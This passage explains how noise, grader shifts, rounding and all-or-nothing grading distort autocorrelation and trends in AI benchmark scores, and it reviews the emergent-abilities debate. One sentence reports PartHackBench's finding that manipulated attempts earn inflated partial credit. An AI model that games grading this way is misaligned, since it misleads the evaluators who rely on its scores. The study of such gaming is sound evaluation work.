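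The size of the correction varied a lot from person to person. Two of the women had similar persistence estimates in the standard model, 0.21 and 0.27. Allowing for noise raised these to 0.69 and 0.33. The first rose more because that woman's ratings were much noisier. The same problem affects comparisons between AI models. Two models may recover from disruptions at the same rate, but if one has more borderline items or attempts fewer items, its scores will have a lower autocorrelation.

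These mood estimates are uncertain (the 95% interval for the 0.69 runs from 0.07 to 0.97) because the noise share and the persistence both had to come from about 90 ratings, and nobody can measure the same day's mood twice. Benchmark testers, by contrast, can repeat an item many times within minutes and measure prediction noise directly.

Even a little noise can make the standard model's 95% intervals unreliable. In simulations by Schuurman and colleagues with 100 time points, the intervals contained the true persistence less than 90% of the time in the mildest case, where noise made up 13% of the variance.

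Timmer's *Modeling noisy time series* gives a clearer example from a much longer series, 10,240 measurements of the slight tremor in a healthy person's outstretched hand, taken over about 35 seconds. Noise and signal had nearly equal variance, so the formula predicts measured persistence to be about half the true value. A simple model that ignored noise estimated persistence at 0.443, and one that included noise estimated it at 0.882.

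Noise also hid the rhythm in the tremor data. The hand trembled regularly, about 7.5 times a second. The model that accounted for noise needed only two terms to capture this rhythm. The model without noise, also with two terms, showed no oscillation, only two disturbances that faded within a few hundredths of a second. A tester who fits a standard autoregressive model to noisy scores could miss daily or weekly cycles in the same way.

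Tschisgale and Wulff reported such cycles in their three-month test of GPT-4o, but their figures suggest that little of the variation was real change of any kind. Scores for single answers had a standard deviation of 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an average of ten answers should vary by about 0.082 from chance alone. The standard deviation of the whole series, calculated from the strength of the cycles and the share of variance credited to them, was about 0.083. The noise share was therefore around 0.97. Even if the model's true score had carried over perfectly from one test to the next, the measured autocorrelation could hardly have exceeded 0.03. Both figures have some sampling error, but too little for real cycles to plausibly account for a fifth of the variance.

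### Differences and rolling averages

Analysts often study daily changes instead of scores, because differencing removes a trend. When the scores are pure noise, the change from Monday to Tuesday is e₂ − e₁ and the change from Tuesday to Wednesday is e₃ − e₂. Tuesday's noise, e₂, enters the first change with a plus sign and the second with a minus sign, so their covariance is −Var(e). Each change has variance 2 Var(e), so the lag 1 autocorrelation is −0.5.

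In the running example, daily changes have a lag 1 autocorrelation of −0.10 in the true score and −0.49 in the observed score. An unlucky score is usually followed by an ordinary one, so drops in the observed score tend to be followed by rises. Someone looking at a chart of the changes might mistake this for the company noticing problems and fixing them within a day. The same pattern appears if the true score follows a random walk, meaning that it wanders with no tendency to return to an average. *Testing for threshold regulation in presence of measurement error* (2020) derives the form of a random walk with added noise, in which changes are correlated only at lag 1. With the noise of the running example and daily steps of 1.8 points, that correlation would be −0.48.

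Rolling averages raise autocorrelation. If a chart shows the average of the last seven daily scores, neighbouring points share six of their seven scores, so for pure noise the lag 1 autocorrelation is 6/7, or about 0.86. It falls by 1/7 with each further day of lag and reaches zero at lag 7. A single very bad day lowers seven points on the chart, which looks like a week-long slump with a sudden start and end.

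The smoothing also makes real persistence hard to recognise. In the running example, the 7-day rolling average has a lag 1 autocorrelation of 0.91, barely higher than the 0.86 for a model that never changes. Averaging each week separately avoids overlapping windows and lowers the noise share from 0.85 to 0.55, because averaging over a week reduces the noise more than the variation in the true score. The week-to-week autocorrelation is then 0.18 for the observed averages and 0.40 for the true ones, compared with zero for pure noise.

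Tests can also overlap in their items. To keep a benchmark fresh, a tester might replace five of the 50 items each day, so that each item is used for ten days. Consecutive tests then share 45 items, and 90% of the data noise carries over from one day to the next. If data noise is half of the total noise, as under Wang's U-shaped curve, a perfectly stable model will have a lag 1 autocorrelation of 0.45. The autocorrelation would be zero if the items stayed the same every day or were all replaced daily.

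### Persistence that comes from the test

Replacing items gradually is one of several ways in which an error can last. Suppose that the shared error sₜ has a persistence of ρ and is unrelated to the model's true score. The derivation above then gains one more term:

r₁ = (φ Var(θ) + ρ Var(s)) / (Var(θ) + Var(s) + Var(e))

The measured autocorrelation is a weighted average of the autocorrelations of the true score, the shared error and the noise, which has an autocorrelation of zero. The contribution of each can't be determined from the average alone, so errors caused by a slow connection can look just like changes in the model.

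Lambert and colleagues found highly persistent errors of this kind in data from heart cells and electrochemistry. One cause they describe is an instrument that responds slowly. Its errors are nearly independent when readings are far apart, but each resembles the last when readings are close together. Testing a model more often can therefore raise the autocorrelation even if neither the model nor the test changes.

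A change of grader is an extreme case, because the error it introduces stays in every later score. Casini, Deng and Perron (2021), in *Theory of Low Frequency Contamination from Nonstationarity and Misspecification*, show that when the mean of a series shifts, the measured covariance rises by the same amount at every lag. If the mean jumps once, by Δ, after a fraction π of a long series, the increase is π(1 − π)Δ².

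Patel and colleagues found a gap of 8.2 points between the most and least lenient of the AI graders they compared. If a tester switched from one to the other halfway through a long series, the covariance at each lag would rise by 0.25 × 8.2², or about 17. For a model that never changes, tested on 50 new items a day, the noise variance is 50 and the lag 1 autocorrelation would be 17/67, or 0.25. With 500 items, the noise variance is 5 and the autocorrelation would be 0.77. The larger test reduces the noise that had partly hidden the shift, so the stable model's scores appear almost as persistent as those of the changing model in the running example.

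Autocorrelation at longer lags helps distinguish true persistence from a change of grader. With a true persistence of 0.8, autocorrelation falls to 0.11 at a lag of ten days, whereas a change of grader in a long series would leave it close to 0.77.

Economists have met the same problem with inflation. Central banks use inflation's persistence to estimate how quickly it returns to its target after a shock. As *A unified theory for ARMA models with varying coefficients* (2021) notes, Levin and Piger found in 2004 that ignoring abrupt changes in the series can make inflation seem more persistent than it is.

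In a series with long memory, autocorrelations fade so slowly that events noticeably influence values far into the future. *Fractional integration and cointegration* (2022) reviews work from 2001 by Diebold and Inoue, who showed that a series which occasionally switches between levels can have the typical signs of long memory. In the settings they studied, they saw little point in calling one description true and the other spurious. That is reasonable for someone who only wants to describe the numbers, but a benchmark tester usually wants to know whether the model or the grader changed, and has records that may settle the question, such as the dates on which the grading model was updated.

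A trend that the analyst leaves in the series has a similar effect, which grows as the series gets longer. Chatbot Arena voters became pickier at a rate of 1.71 points a month. If the grader of a daily test with 500 new items became stricter at that rate, the scores of an unchanging model would have a lag 1 autocorrelation of about 0.3 after three months and almost 0.9 after a year. Subtracting a fitted line removes this effect only if the trend is straight, and scores on a single benchmark usually follow a curve. Casini and colleagues point out that removing a straight line from a curved trend leaves extra persistence in the series.

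Such shifts can also make some statistical tests miss real effects, as Casini and colleagues show. Methods like the Newey–West standard errors that Tschisgale and Wulff used add up covariances over many lags, and if a shift has raised all of them, the sum is too large. The problem gets worse as the method includes more lags. In a series with a score every three hours, a one-week window includes 56 lags.

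### Short series

Even without noise or shared errors, the autocorrelation calculated from a short series is too low on average. The tester doesn't know the long-run average score, so the calculation subtracts the average of the observed scores instead. If a model performs well for most of a two-week test, the good days raise the observed average, and many of them end up close to it. The deviations from this average must add up to zero, so some days always count as below average to offset those above.

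The size of the bias depends on the estimation method. For the r₁ formula used in this section, Krone, Albers and Timmerman (2015), in *A comparative simulation study of AR(1) estimators in short time series*, give a bias of about −(1 + 4φ)/T. For the maximum likelihood method, which chooses the persistence that makes the observed series most probable, the bias is about −(1 + 3φ)/T. If a tester could observe the true score in the running example directly, r₁ would average 0.75 over 90 days and 0.52 over 15 days, instead of 0.80. Krone and colleagues cite a standard recommendation to use at least 50 time points.

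Public series can be much shorter than that. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues published daily accuracy for 17 to 31 August 2026, which gives 15 points per model. They saw small fluctuations in every model, the largest in two DeepSeek models, and suggested that models may both improve and degrade after release. Fifteen points are too few to test that suggestion with autocorrelation. A stable model's scores would give an autocorrelation anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.4. For the noisy scores in the running example, where the true persistence is 0.8, the average autocorrelation over 15 days would be almost exactly zero.

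Researchers can correct the short-series bias, but doing so can make the estimates less precise. Sørbye, Nicolau and Rue (2020), in *Model-based bias correction for short AR(1) and AR(2) processes*, simulated many series with known persistence and used them to convert each raw estimate into a corrected one. For series of 15 points, the correction reduced the average bias from −0.080 to −0.0015 but raised the variance from 0.055 to 0.084. The typical error of a single estimate grew slightly, from 0.26 to 0.29. With 30 points, the correction removed the bias with almost no loss of precision. The method assumes that the series contains no measurement noise, so on benchmark scores it would at best recover (1 − λ)φ, not φ.

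### The highest value that real change can produce

In a series with a stable average, φ cannot exceed 1, so by the formula r₁ = (1 − λ)φ, the autocorrelation cannot exceed 1 − λ. A tester can calculate this limit before interpreting any result, because λ is the noise variance, calculated from the number of items and attempts, divided by the variance of the observed scores.

With 50 new items a day in the running example, the ceiling on the measured autocorrelation is 0.15. Over 90 days the measurement has a standard error of about 0.1, so a result near zero could come from a model whose true score changes completely from day to day or from one whose problems last for weeks. With 500 items a day, the ceiling is 0.64. If a tester then measured 0.1, the true persistence would probably be below 0.5, and long-lasting problems could not account for most of the real variation.

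An autocorrelation well above the ceiling suggests that the tester has made a mistake about the noise. The noise may carry over between days, as it does with rolling averages or gradually replaced items. For the stable model whose tester replaced five items a day, noise accounts for all of the variance in scores, so the ceiling is zero, but the autocorrelation is 0.45. The tester may also have overestimated the noise by applying the binomial formula to a fixed set of items.

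A high autocorrelation below the ceiling shows that something affecting the scores persists, but the source could be the model, the grader or the connection. Testers who have saved the model's answers can regrade them all with a single version of the grader. If the persistence disappears, it came from the grading. They can also run a second model, known to be unchanged, on the same items with the same grader each day. Any lasting movement in its scores must come from the test.

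## Rounding and the steps of the score scale

A website that prints whole percentages shows 49% for a score of 49.4% and 50% for a score of 49.6%. The autocorrelation formulas so far have left out this rounding, which does little harm unless scores usually vary by less than one rounding step.

### Three sources of steps

With n pass/fail items, the step h is 1/n, which is 2 points for 50 items and 0.2 points for 500. The binomial noise already includes these steps, so adding a separate rounding error would count their effect twice.

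Graders who choose from a few grades round each answer's score before the scores are averaged. On a scale from 1 to 5, an answer that deserves 3.6 and one that deserves 4.4 both get a 4. The average over 100 answers moves in steps of 0.01, which makes the scale look finer than it is. If the answers vary widely in quality, the average still reflects small changes, because when every answer improves by 0.1, about one in ten crosses a rounding boundary and gains a whole grade. But if all the answers deserve between 3.6 and 4.2, the same improvement leaves the average at exactly 4.

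Websites and papers also round the final score. Models that solve 100, 101, 102 and 103 of the 164 problems in HumanEval get published scores of 61%, 62%, 62% and 63%. One more solved problem may therefore raise the published score by a percentage point or not at all.

### Comparing the step with the noise

Steps matter when they are large compared with the variation in the scores. On a benchmark of n pass/fail items, each passed with probability p, one more pass raises the score by one step. The binomial noise, measured in steps, is therefore the standard deviation of the number of passes, √(np(1 − p)).

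| Items | Score of 50% | Score of 90% | Score of 98% | Score of 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.5 steps | 2.1 steps | 1.0 step | 0.2 steps |
| 500 | 11.2 steps | 6.7 steps | 3.1 steps | 0.7 steps |
| 5,000 | 35.4 steps | 21.2 steps | 9.9 steps | 2.2 steps |

Steps are most visible for near-perfect scores and rare failures. If an unchanging model has a true score of 50% and is tested on 50 new items each day, two consecutive daily scores are identical about 8% of the time. At a true score of 98%, they are identical about 31% of the time, so a short run of equal scores is weak evidence that the model is stable.

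Rounding scores for publication can make the steps of the scale larger than the noise. At a score of 50%, a test with 5,000 items has noise of 0.7 points, which is 35 steps if each step is one item, but only 0.7 steps on a scale of whole percentages. Such rounding can lose more information when the test is more precise.

Scores from repeated runs on the same items can also vary very little. In the five runs of GPT-6 Astra on 50 computer tasks, only two tasks gave mixed results, so every run scored 84%, 86% or 88%. If a model always gives the same answers, a slight decline changes its score only if the model fails a task it used to pass.

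### Small steps act like extra noise

When scores range over many steps, a score is equally likely to fall anywhere between two neighbouring values on the scale. Rounding to the nearest value then gives an error x that is spread evenly between −h/2 and h/2. Its average is zero and its variance is

(1/h) ∫ x² dx = h²/12

with the integral running from −h/2 to h/2. The standard deviation is about 0.29 steps. Rounding to whole percentages therefore adds only 0.08 to the variance, measured in squared points.

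If scores also move by a good part of a step between tests, the rounding errors are nearly independent from one test to the next. They leave the covariance between neighbouring scores almost unchanged and add only to the variance. With V for the variance of the scores before rounding, the autocorrelation becomes

r₁ × V / (V + h²/12)

In the running example with 5,000 new items a day, V is 9.5. Rounding the published scores to whole percentages lowers the lag 1 autocorrelation from 0.76 to 0.75, a change too small to notice.

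Radio astronomers have the same problem, because their receivers turn a continuous signal into whole numbers. Benkevitch, Rogers and colleagues (2016), in *Van Vleck correction generalization for complex correlators with multilevel quantization*, studied a telescope in Western Australia that stores signals on 15 levels. A signal with a standard deviation of one step has a standard deviation of 1.041 steps after rounding, which matches √(1 + 1/12).

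How much variation is enough depends on the shape of the distribution. *Sample variance of rounded variables* (An, 2021) derives exact expressions for the mean and variance of rounded values. For normally distributed scores, these imply that a standard deviation of half a step is enough, because the average of the rounded scores then lies within 0.002 steps of the true average. With a standard deviation of 0.3 steps, the error can reach 0.05 steps. The error shrinks more slowly with increasing variation for distributions with a sharp peak and long tails, such as the scores of a service that performs almost identically on most days and very badly on a few.

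### When steps are larger than the variation

With very coarse steps, the results depend on where the average lies between two values of the scale. The table shows this for the running example's true score, which has a standard deviation of 3 points and a persistence of 0.8. The table's values assume normally distributed scores and no measurement noise, so rounding causes all the differences. "On a step" means the average is a value on the scale, and "midway" means it lies halfway between two neighbouring values.

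| Step (h) | Standard deviation expected from h²/12 | Standard deviation, average on a step | Standard deviation, average midway | Autocorrelation, average on a step | Autocorrelation, average midway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| 2 points | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 5 points | 3.3 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| 10 points | 4.2 | 3.1 | 5.0 | 0.49 | 0.59 |
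| 20 points | 6.5 | 0.6 | 10.0 | 0.23 | 0.59 |

For steps of up to 5 points, the h²/12 rule works well and the position of the average makes no difference. With a step of 10 points, the position matters a lot. The rounded score is 50% on about nine days in ten if the average is 50%, but switches between 50% and 60% if the average is 55%. If a model improved from 50% to 55% and nothing else changed, its scores would seem to have become more erratic and more persistent.

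When the score moves in 20-point steps and its average falls on a step, the score differs from its usual value on only about one day in 1,200. A three-month series would almost always be constant, which would leave its autocorrelation undefined because the variance in the denominator is zero.

The same thing happens with finer rounding when the true score varies less. If its standard deviation were 0.3 points, whole percentages would be as coarse as 10-point steps are here. A true score that rose gradually from 49.4% to 49.6% over three months would appear as about six weeks at 49% followed by six weeks at 50%. The published score would change five times as much as the true score, all on a single day.

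Long flat runs look like persistence, but rounding actually lowers the autocorrelation of a normally distributed series, as La Spada and Lillo (2018), in *The effect of round-off error on long memory processes*, explain. They use a general formula for what happens to a correlation ρ when the same function, such as rounding, is applied to both variables:

w₁ρ + w₂ρ² + w₃ρ³ + …

The weights w₁, w₂, w₃, … are never negative, add up to 1 and depend on the function. The higher powers of ρ are smaller than ρ when ρ lies between 0 and 1, so the weighted average of the powers is smaller than ρ too. When the average score lies on a step, coarser rounding shifts weight from ρ to the higher powers. In the formula for r₁, days in a flat run at the average add nothing to the numerator.

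Flat runs contain information about the size of the variation. La Spada and Lillo point out that if the average lies on a step, the standard deviation can be calculated from the share of values that round to that step. For example, when 90% of days show the same score, the standard deviation is about 0.3 steps. Comparing how often the score lands one step above and one step below also gives an estimate of the average's position.

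### A series cut into pass and fail

The coarsest possible scale has two values, as when a status page reports only whether each day's score was above or below the long-run average. If the original series is normally distributed, an exact formula gives the autocorrelation of the two-valued series.

Measure each day's deviation from the average in standard deviations, and call yesterday's value a. If the autocorrelation is ρ, today's value is

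ρa + √(1 − ρ²) b

where b is a new random value, independent of a. Plot a and b as the coordinates of a point. Both are normally distributed with the same spread, so the point is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. One straight line through the centre separates the points with yesterday above average from those with yesterday below, and another line does the same for today. The lines cross at an angle of arccos ρ. The two days fall on opposite sides of the average when the point lies in one of the two wedges between the lines, which happens with probability arccos(ρ)/π.

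With a pass counted as 1 and a fail as −1, the autocorrelation is the probability that the two days agree minus the probability that they disagree:

1 − 2 arccos(ρ)/π = (2/π) arcsin ρ

For ρ = 0.8, the lines cross at 37 degrees and the days disagree 20.5% of the time, which gives an autocorrelation of 0.59. Benkevitch and colleagues credit this arcsine law to a 1966 paper by Van Vleck and Middleton. To recover the original autocorrelation from a measured value r, a tester can invert it:

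ρ = sin(πr/2)

| Lag | Before the cut | After the cut | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.80 | 0.59 | 74% |
| 2 days | 0.64 | 0.44 | 69% |
| 3 days | 0.51 | 0.34 | 67% |
| 7 days | 0.21 | 0.13 | 64% |

Measurement noise lowers the autocorrelation by the same factor at every lag, whereas the cut lowers it by a larger factor at long lags than at short ones. Dividing the lag 2 value by the lag 1 value cancels the effect of noise but not that of the cut, and would here give a persistence of 0.75 instead of 0.8. The inverse formula should therefore be applied first, at each lag, and any correction for noise afterwards. The formula only restores the autocorrelation of the scores before the cut, so if those scores contained noise, the result is (1 − λ)φ rather than φ.

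The correction doesn't restore lost precision either. At low correlations, it multiplies both the estimate and its standard error by about 1.6. With 90 days of data, the standard error rises from about 0.11 to 0.17.

The formula also fails if the cut is not at the average. Suppose an alarm goes off whenever the true score in the running example is more than 5 points below average, which happens on about 5% of days. The series of alarms has an autocorrelation of 0.47, which the inverse formula would turn into 0.67 instead of 0.8. Benkevitch and colleagues give a general formula for any number of levels and any thresholds. It requires the standard deviation of the signal before rounding, which they estimate from the rounded values. In their simulations with 15 levels, the correction reduced a typical error in the correlation from about 6% to 0.1% or less.

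If a score is recorded only as pass or fail, the standard deviation of the underlying score cannot be recovered. *One-Bit Covariance Reconstruction with Non-zero Thresholds* (2023) notes that the arcsine law gives no information about variance. A score that swings by 3 points around the threshold can produce exactly the same passes and fails as one that swings by 0.3 points.

Moving the threshold solves this problem. *Covariance Recovery for One-Bit Sampled Data With Time-Varying Sampling Thresholds-Part I* (2022) adapts the arcsine law to a threshold that changes from one measurement to the next. *Covariance Recovery for One-Bit Sampled Data With Time-Varying Sampling Thresholds-Part II* (2022) shows that a random threshold with a known distribution lets one recover variance and autocorrelation, even when the variance changes over time. To see why, suppose a tester draws a new threshold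 each day from a normal distribution centred 3 points above the average score, with a standard deviation of 3 points. A score with a standard deviation of 3 points would pass on 24% of days, and one with a standard deviation of 0.3 points on 16%.

### Rounded series with long memory

Coarse rounding can also distort estimates of long memory, the very slow fading of autocorrelations. La Spada and Lillo measure long memory with the Hurst exponent H, which lies between 0.5 and 1. At long lags k, the autocovariance shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(2H − 2), so a higher H means longer memory. They prove that rounding leaves H itself unchanged, because at long lags it multiplies all autocorrelations by the same factor.

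Estimates from finite series were still too low. La Spada and Lillo simulated 1,000 series of 16,384 time points each, with H = 0.85, and rounded them so coarsely that 89% of the values became zero. They applied the local Whittle estimator, which infers H from how strongly a series fluctuates at low frequencies.

| Frequencies used | Average estimate without rounding | Average estimate with rounding | Middle 95% of estimates with rounding |
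|---|---|---|---|
| Few, only the slowest | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.72 to 0.91 |
| Many | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.72 to 0.78 |

Rounding adds short-lived variation, which mostly affects the faster fluctuations. Leaving these fluctuations out of the analysis reduces the resulting error but makes the estimate much less precise. The bias was far smaller with a step of about 1.4 standard deviations, with average estimates of 0.85 and 0.83. Most benchmark series are too short for this kind of analysis, but the problem could arise with years of hourly scores in whole percentages.

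### Scores near the end of the scale

Scores close to 0% or 100% pile up at the end of the scale. Psychologists call this a floor effect when it happens at the bottom. For example, healthy people may rate their distress as zero on most days. Studies had found that people with more distress on average also have more persistent distress. Terluin and colleagues suspected that this was an artefact, because the floor effect might make persistence look too low in people with little distress.

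However, a floor does not always lower autocorrelation. *Skewness and Staging* (Haqiqatkhah, Ryan and Hamaker, 2023) describes a model in which a distress rating from 0 to 7 is the number of lit bulbs out of seven. Each day, a lit bulb stays lit with probability α and a dark bulb lights up with probability β. The autocorrelation at lag k is (α − β)ᵏ, regardless of where on the scale the ratings lie. With α = 0.85 and β = 0.4, about five bulbs are lit on average. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, the average is below one and the rating is often zero. The lag 1 autocorrelation is 0.45 in both cases. A benchmark whose items switch between pass and fail in this way would keep its autocorrelation even with scores close to 100%. An alarm threshold far from the average does lower autocorrelation, because it hides all the variation on one side.

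Haqiqatkhah and colleagues then tested whether floor effects create a false link between average and persistence. They simulated 72,000 datasets in which the two were unrelated, each with 25 to 100 people and 25 to 100 time points. Three of the four models that generated the data produced floor effects. They analysed every dataset with a standard autoregressive model that assumes normally distributed scores.

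The direction of the error depended on how the model treated people's random daily changes. When it assumed that these changes were equally large for everyone, the estimated correlation tended to be falsely negative, averaging −0.34 in the worst case. This is the opposite of what Terluin and colleagues had feared. With the size of the changes estimated separately for each person, the errors were smaller but mostly positive when many people had low averages, reaching 0.18. In the worst case, 26% of datasets then had a significant positive correlation, although the acceptable rate was 2.5%.

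Longer series reduced the bias, but adding people often made false positives more common, because the intervals narrowed around a wrong value. A researcher who asks whether stronger AI models have more persistent problems than weaker ones could run into the same problem, because the stronger models' scores would lie closer to 100%. Adding more models to the comparison would not correct the bias.

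### Preserving information with randomness

If a model's true score is always 62.3% and a tester measures it every day without noise, ordinary rounding gives 62% each time, and averaging over more days does not recover the missing 0.3 points. Randomised rounding gives 63% with probability 0.3 and 62% with probability 0.7, so the long-run average is 62.3%. After 90 days, the average of the rounded scores has a standard error of 0.05 points.

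Weiß and Zhu (2024), in *Mean-preserving Rounding Integer-valued ARMA Models*, use randomised rounding to build models of whole-number time series. If the step size is h and a value lies a fraction f of a step above the step below it, randomised rounding adds a variance of f(1 − f)h², which is at most 0.25h². Averaged over all fractions, the added variance is h²/6, twice as much as with ordinary rounding. But the autocorrelation has a simple formula, which models based on ordinary rounding lack.

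When the random choices are independent from day to day, they add only measurement noise and leave the covariance between days unchanged. In the running example with 10-point steps, randomised rounding would give a lag 1 autocorrelation of 0.30 if the average is on a step and 0.26 if it is midway. These values are lower than the 0.49 and 0.59 from ordinary rounding, but they depend less on the position of the average. The autocorrelation still shrinks by exactly a fifth with each extra day. Methods that correct for noise therefore work on these scores.

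Drawing new pass/fail items has the same effect as randomised rounding. A model with a 62.3% chance of passing a random item gets a 1 with probability 0.623 and a 0 otherwise. The formula r₁ = (1 − λ)φ therefore holds despite the steps, whether a test has 50 new items or only one. Random variation also reduces the distortion from later rounding. Once the scores' standard deviation exceeds about half a step, the printed scores fall on either side of the true average in nearly the right proportions. Engineers sometimes add noise, called dither, to a signal for this purpose.

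Ordinary rounding inside a process can permanently destroy information. Kachour (2009), in *p-Order Rounded Integer-Valued Autoregressive (RINAR(p)) Process*, studies series in which each value is a rounded function of earlier values plus random whole-number changes. If the function takes half of the previous value, adds a constant and rounds the result, constants of 0.1 and 0.4 produce the same series, so no amount of data could distinguish them. In the model by Weiß and Zhu, which rounds at random, the two constants would give different averages.

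### Why testers should publish raw counts

Randomised rounding makes a single score less accurate, since its error can be almost a full step instead of at most half a step. Publishing the numbers of passes and attempts avoids that trade-off. Readers can also use the counts to work out how much noise to expect, which they cannot do from a percentage alone, and later statistical models can use the exact probability of each count. Results for each item are even more useful for comparisons between dates.

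Rounding loses the most information when failures are rare. On a safety test with 520 prompts, three to seven failures all round to a failure rate of 1%, so a doubling can go unnoticed. If a model fails on one prompt a day for 30 days, the published rate is 0% every day, although the counts add up to 30 failures in 15,600 attempts.

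## All-or-nothing grading and the shape of a trend

Many benchmarks give no credit for an answer that is nearly right. A sum with one wrong digit fails, and so does a program that passes nine of its ten tests. This grading distorts trends even when the total score isn't rounded. A model that improves steadily can seem to make no progress for several releases and then suddenly succeed.

### Multiplying the steps

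Suppose an answer needs k correct steps and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. The pass rate is then pᵏ. With ten steps, raising per-step accuracy from 80% to 95% raises the pass rate from 11% to 60%. The table shows five releases of a hypothetical model, each 10 percentage points more accurate per step than the last.

| Per-step accuracy | Pass rate, 5 steps | Pass rate, 10 steps | Chance of no passes on 100 ten-step items |
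|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 91% |
| 60% | 8% | 0.6% | 55% |
| 70% | 17% | 2.8% | 6% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 0% |

For a task with k steps, the slope of the pass rate pᵏ with respect to per-step accuracy p is kpᵏ⁻¹. One more point of per-step accuracy therefore adds about 0.02 points to the ten-step pass rate when p is 50%, 1.3 points when it is 80% and 6.3 points when it is 95%. The same magnification applies to declines, so a slight loss of reliability in a strong model can look like a collapse.

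Small tests make the jump sharper. A model with a per-step accuracy of 54% has a true pass rate of about 0.2% on ten-step items. On 100 such items, it scores zero about 82% of the time. On 10,000 items, it would pass about 20. When an ability seems to appear therefore depends partly on test size.

The threshold for counting a skill as acquired can change how similar the order of learning looks across models. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compared the order in which different models acquired skills during training. The average correlation between two models' orders was 0.86 when a skill counted as acquired at 50% accuracy, but 0.53 when it counted as acquired at half of the model's own best score.

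The formula pᵏ exaggerates the effect for real tasks because their steps are not independent. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) tests AI agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim, with about 27 graded checkpoints each. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8% of the credit. If it had passed each checkpoint independently with a probability of 54.8%, it would have completed fewer than one task in ten million. It completed 20.6% of the tasks because its successes were concentrated in certain tasks. Completion still fell almost to zero on the longest tasks, while partial scores stayed high.

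### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers saw many such jumps when they compared models of increasing size. In 2022, Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and large models have it, so nobody can predict it by extrapolating from the small ones. This worried safety researchers, because a dangerous ability might appear without warning.

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) offered another explanation. Language models write in tokens, short pieces of text such as a digit or part of a word. Suppose the probability p of a correct token rises smoothly as models grow. The probability that all L tokens of an answer are correct is then about pᴸ, which rises sharply. The expected number of wrong tokens, about L(1 − p), falls in proportion to the improvement in p.

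Schaeffer and colleagues tested the effect of all-or-nothing grading on four GPT-3 models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters, which multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, accuracy jumped as model size increased. The improvement became smooth when they scored the same outputs by edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. With enough extra test items, even the smallest model scored above chance on the original all-or-nothing measure.

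Schaeffer and colleagues then looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. Over 92% of the emergent abilities that others had listed there appeared under either exact match or a metric that gives a point if the model assigns the highest probability to the right option. Both metrics are widely used, which probably accounts for some of this concentration. In a more direct test, they took tasks on which Google's LaMDA models had shown a jump and found that the jumps disappeared when they switched to the Brier score, the squared error of the model's probabilities.

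They also created jumps on purpose. They trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, and the average error fell smoothly with network size. When they instead counted the images with an error below a fixed cutoff, an "ability" suddenly appeared. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) found that trained models' scores jumped on tasks with several parts but rose gradually on single-part tasks.

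These experiments show that scores can jump without a sudden change in the model. That doesn't make every reported jump an artefact, and Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly declined to claim that it does. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored checkpoints on MMLU and C-Eval, two multiple-choice knowledge tests. Accuracy, the Brier score and the probability of the correct option all began to improve only after the training loss (the model's average prediction error) had fallen below a threshold. A survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), adds that the distribution of results across training runs with different random seeds can have two separate peaks, which a smoother metric does not remove.

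*Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concluded that the choice of metric explains some sharp changes in scores but not all. Sharp changes also appear in continuous scores and in models' internal representations during single training runs. Continuous scores can therefore rule out one explanation for a jump, but it is still an open question which jumps reflect a real change in a model's internal mechanisms.

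### When only full success counts

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) objected in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* that smooth metrics give little information about the result people care about. Someone who needs a correct sum gains nothing from a wrong answer with fewer wrong digits. For them, the jump in pass rates is real, even if it comes from gradual improvement in the model. Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that the best metric depends on human preferences, and *OSWorld 2.0* uses full completion as its main score.

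Partial credit preserves information that pass rates lose. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 46 long computing tasks, each split into separately graded subtasks. Ten models completed no task perfectly, so they all tied with a strict pass rate of zero. One of them, Kimi K2.6, still earned at least 75% of the credit on five tasks. Across all models, 63% of attempts earned between 5% and 95% of the credit.

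However, partial scores and pass rates measure different things, and their correlation in this test was only 0.74. A partial score can rise because models finish more of the easy subtasks while still failing the same final one. It may also count progress that no longer exists. *PartHackBench* (Yang, Xie and Xiong, 2026) paired attempts that had made equal real progress and found that one partial-credit scheme scored the manipulated attempt 0.25 higher on average. Publishing both scores lets a tester show early progress without presenting it as finished work.

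### Measuring very low pass rates

Another way to reveal early progress is to keep the strict grading and make far more attempts. Hu and colleagues propose a method called PassUntil, in which a model attempts an item until it has passed r times. The estimated pass rate is r/K, where K is the number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts per item, they could measure pass rates of around 0.001% in models with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters.

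The small models turned out to be improving all along. On three benchmarks, the pass rate followed

pass rate = exp(−cN^(−α))

where N is the number of parameters and c and α are constants. On this curve, log(−log(pass rate)) is a straight line when plotted against log N. From smaller models, Hu and colleagues predicted that their largest model would pass 5.987% of attempts on HumanEval, and it passed 5.990%. That was the best of four predictions made with their item-by-item method. The worst, on a task about guessing films from emojis, was 19% too high.

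Some jumps survived the finer measurement. On five of eight tasks that required learning unusual patterns from examples, improvement sped up with model size by more than the formula allows. Multiplying steps cannot explain this. If every step i follows the formula, the whole task satisfies

−log(pass rate) = Σ cᵢN^(−αᵢ)

As models grow, the terms for the fastest-improving steps vanish first, so improvement on this scale depends more and more on the slowest steps and slows down. Hu and colleagues suggest instead that large models contain several mechanisms for the same task and that the best one takes over. However, they call their check of this idea superficial, and each task had only 20 questions.

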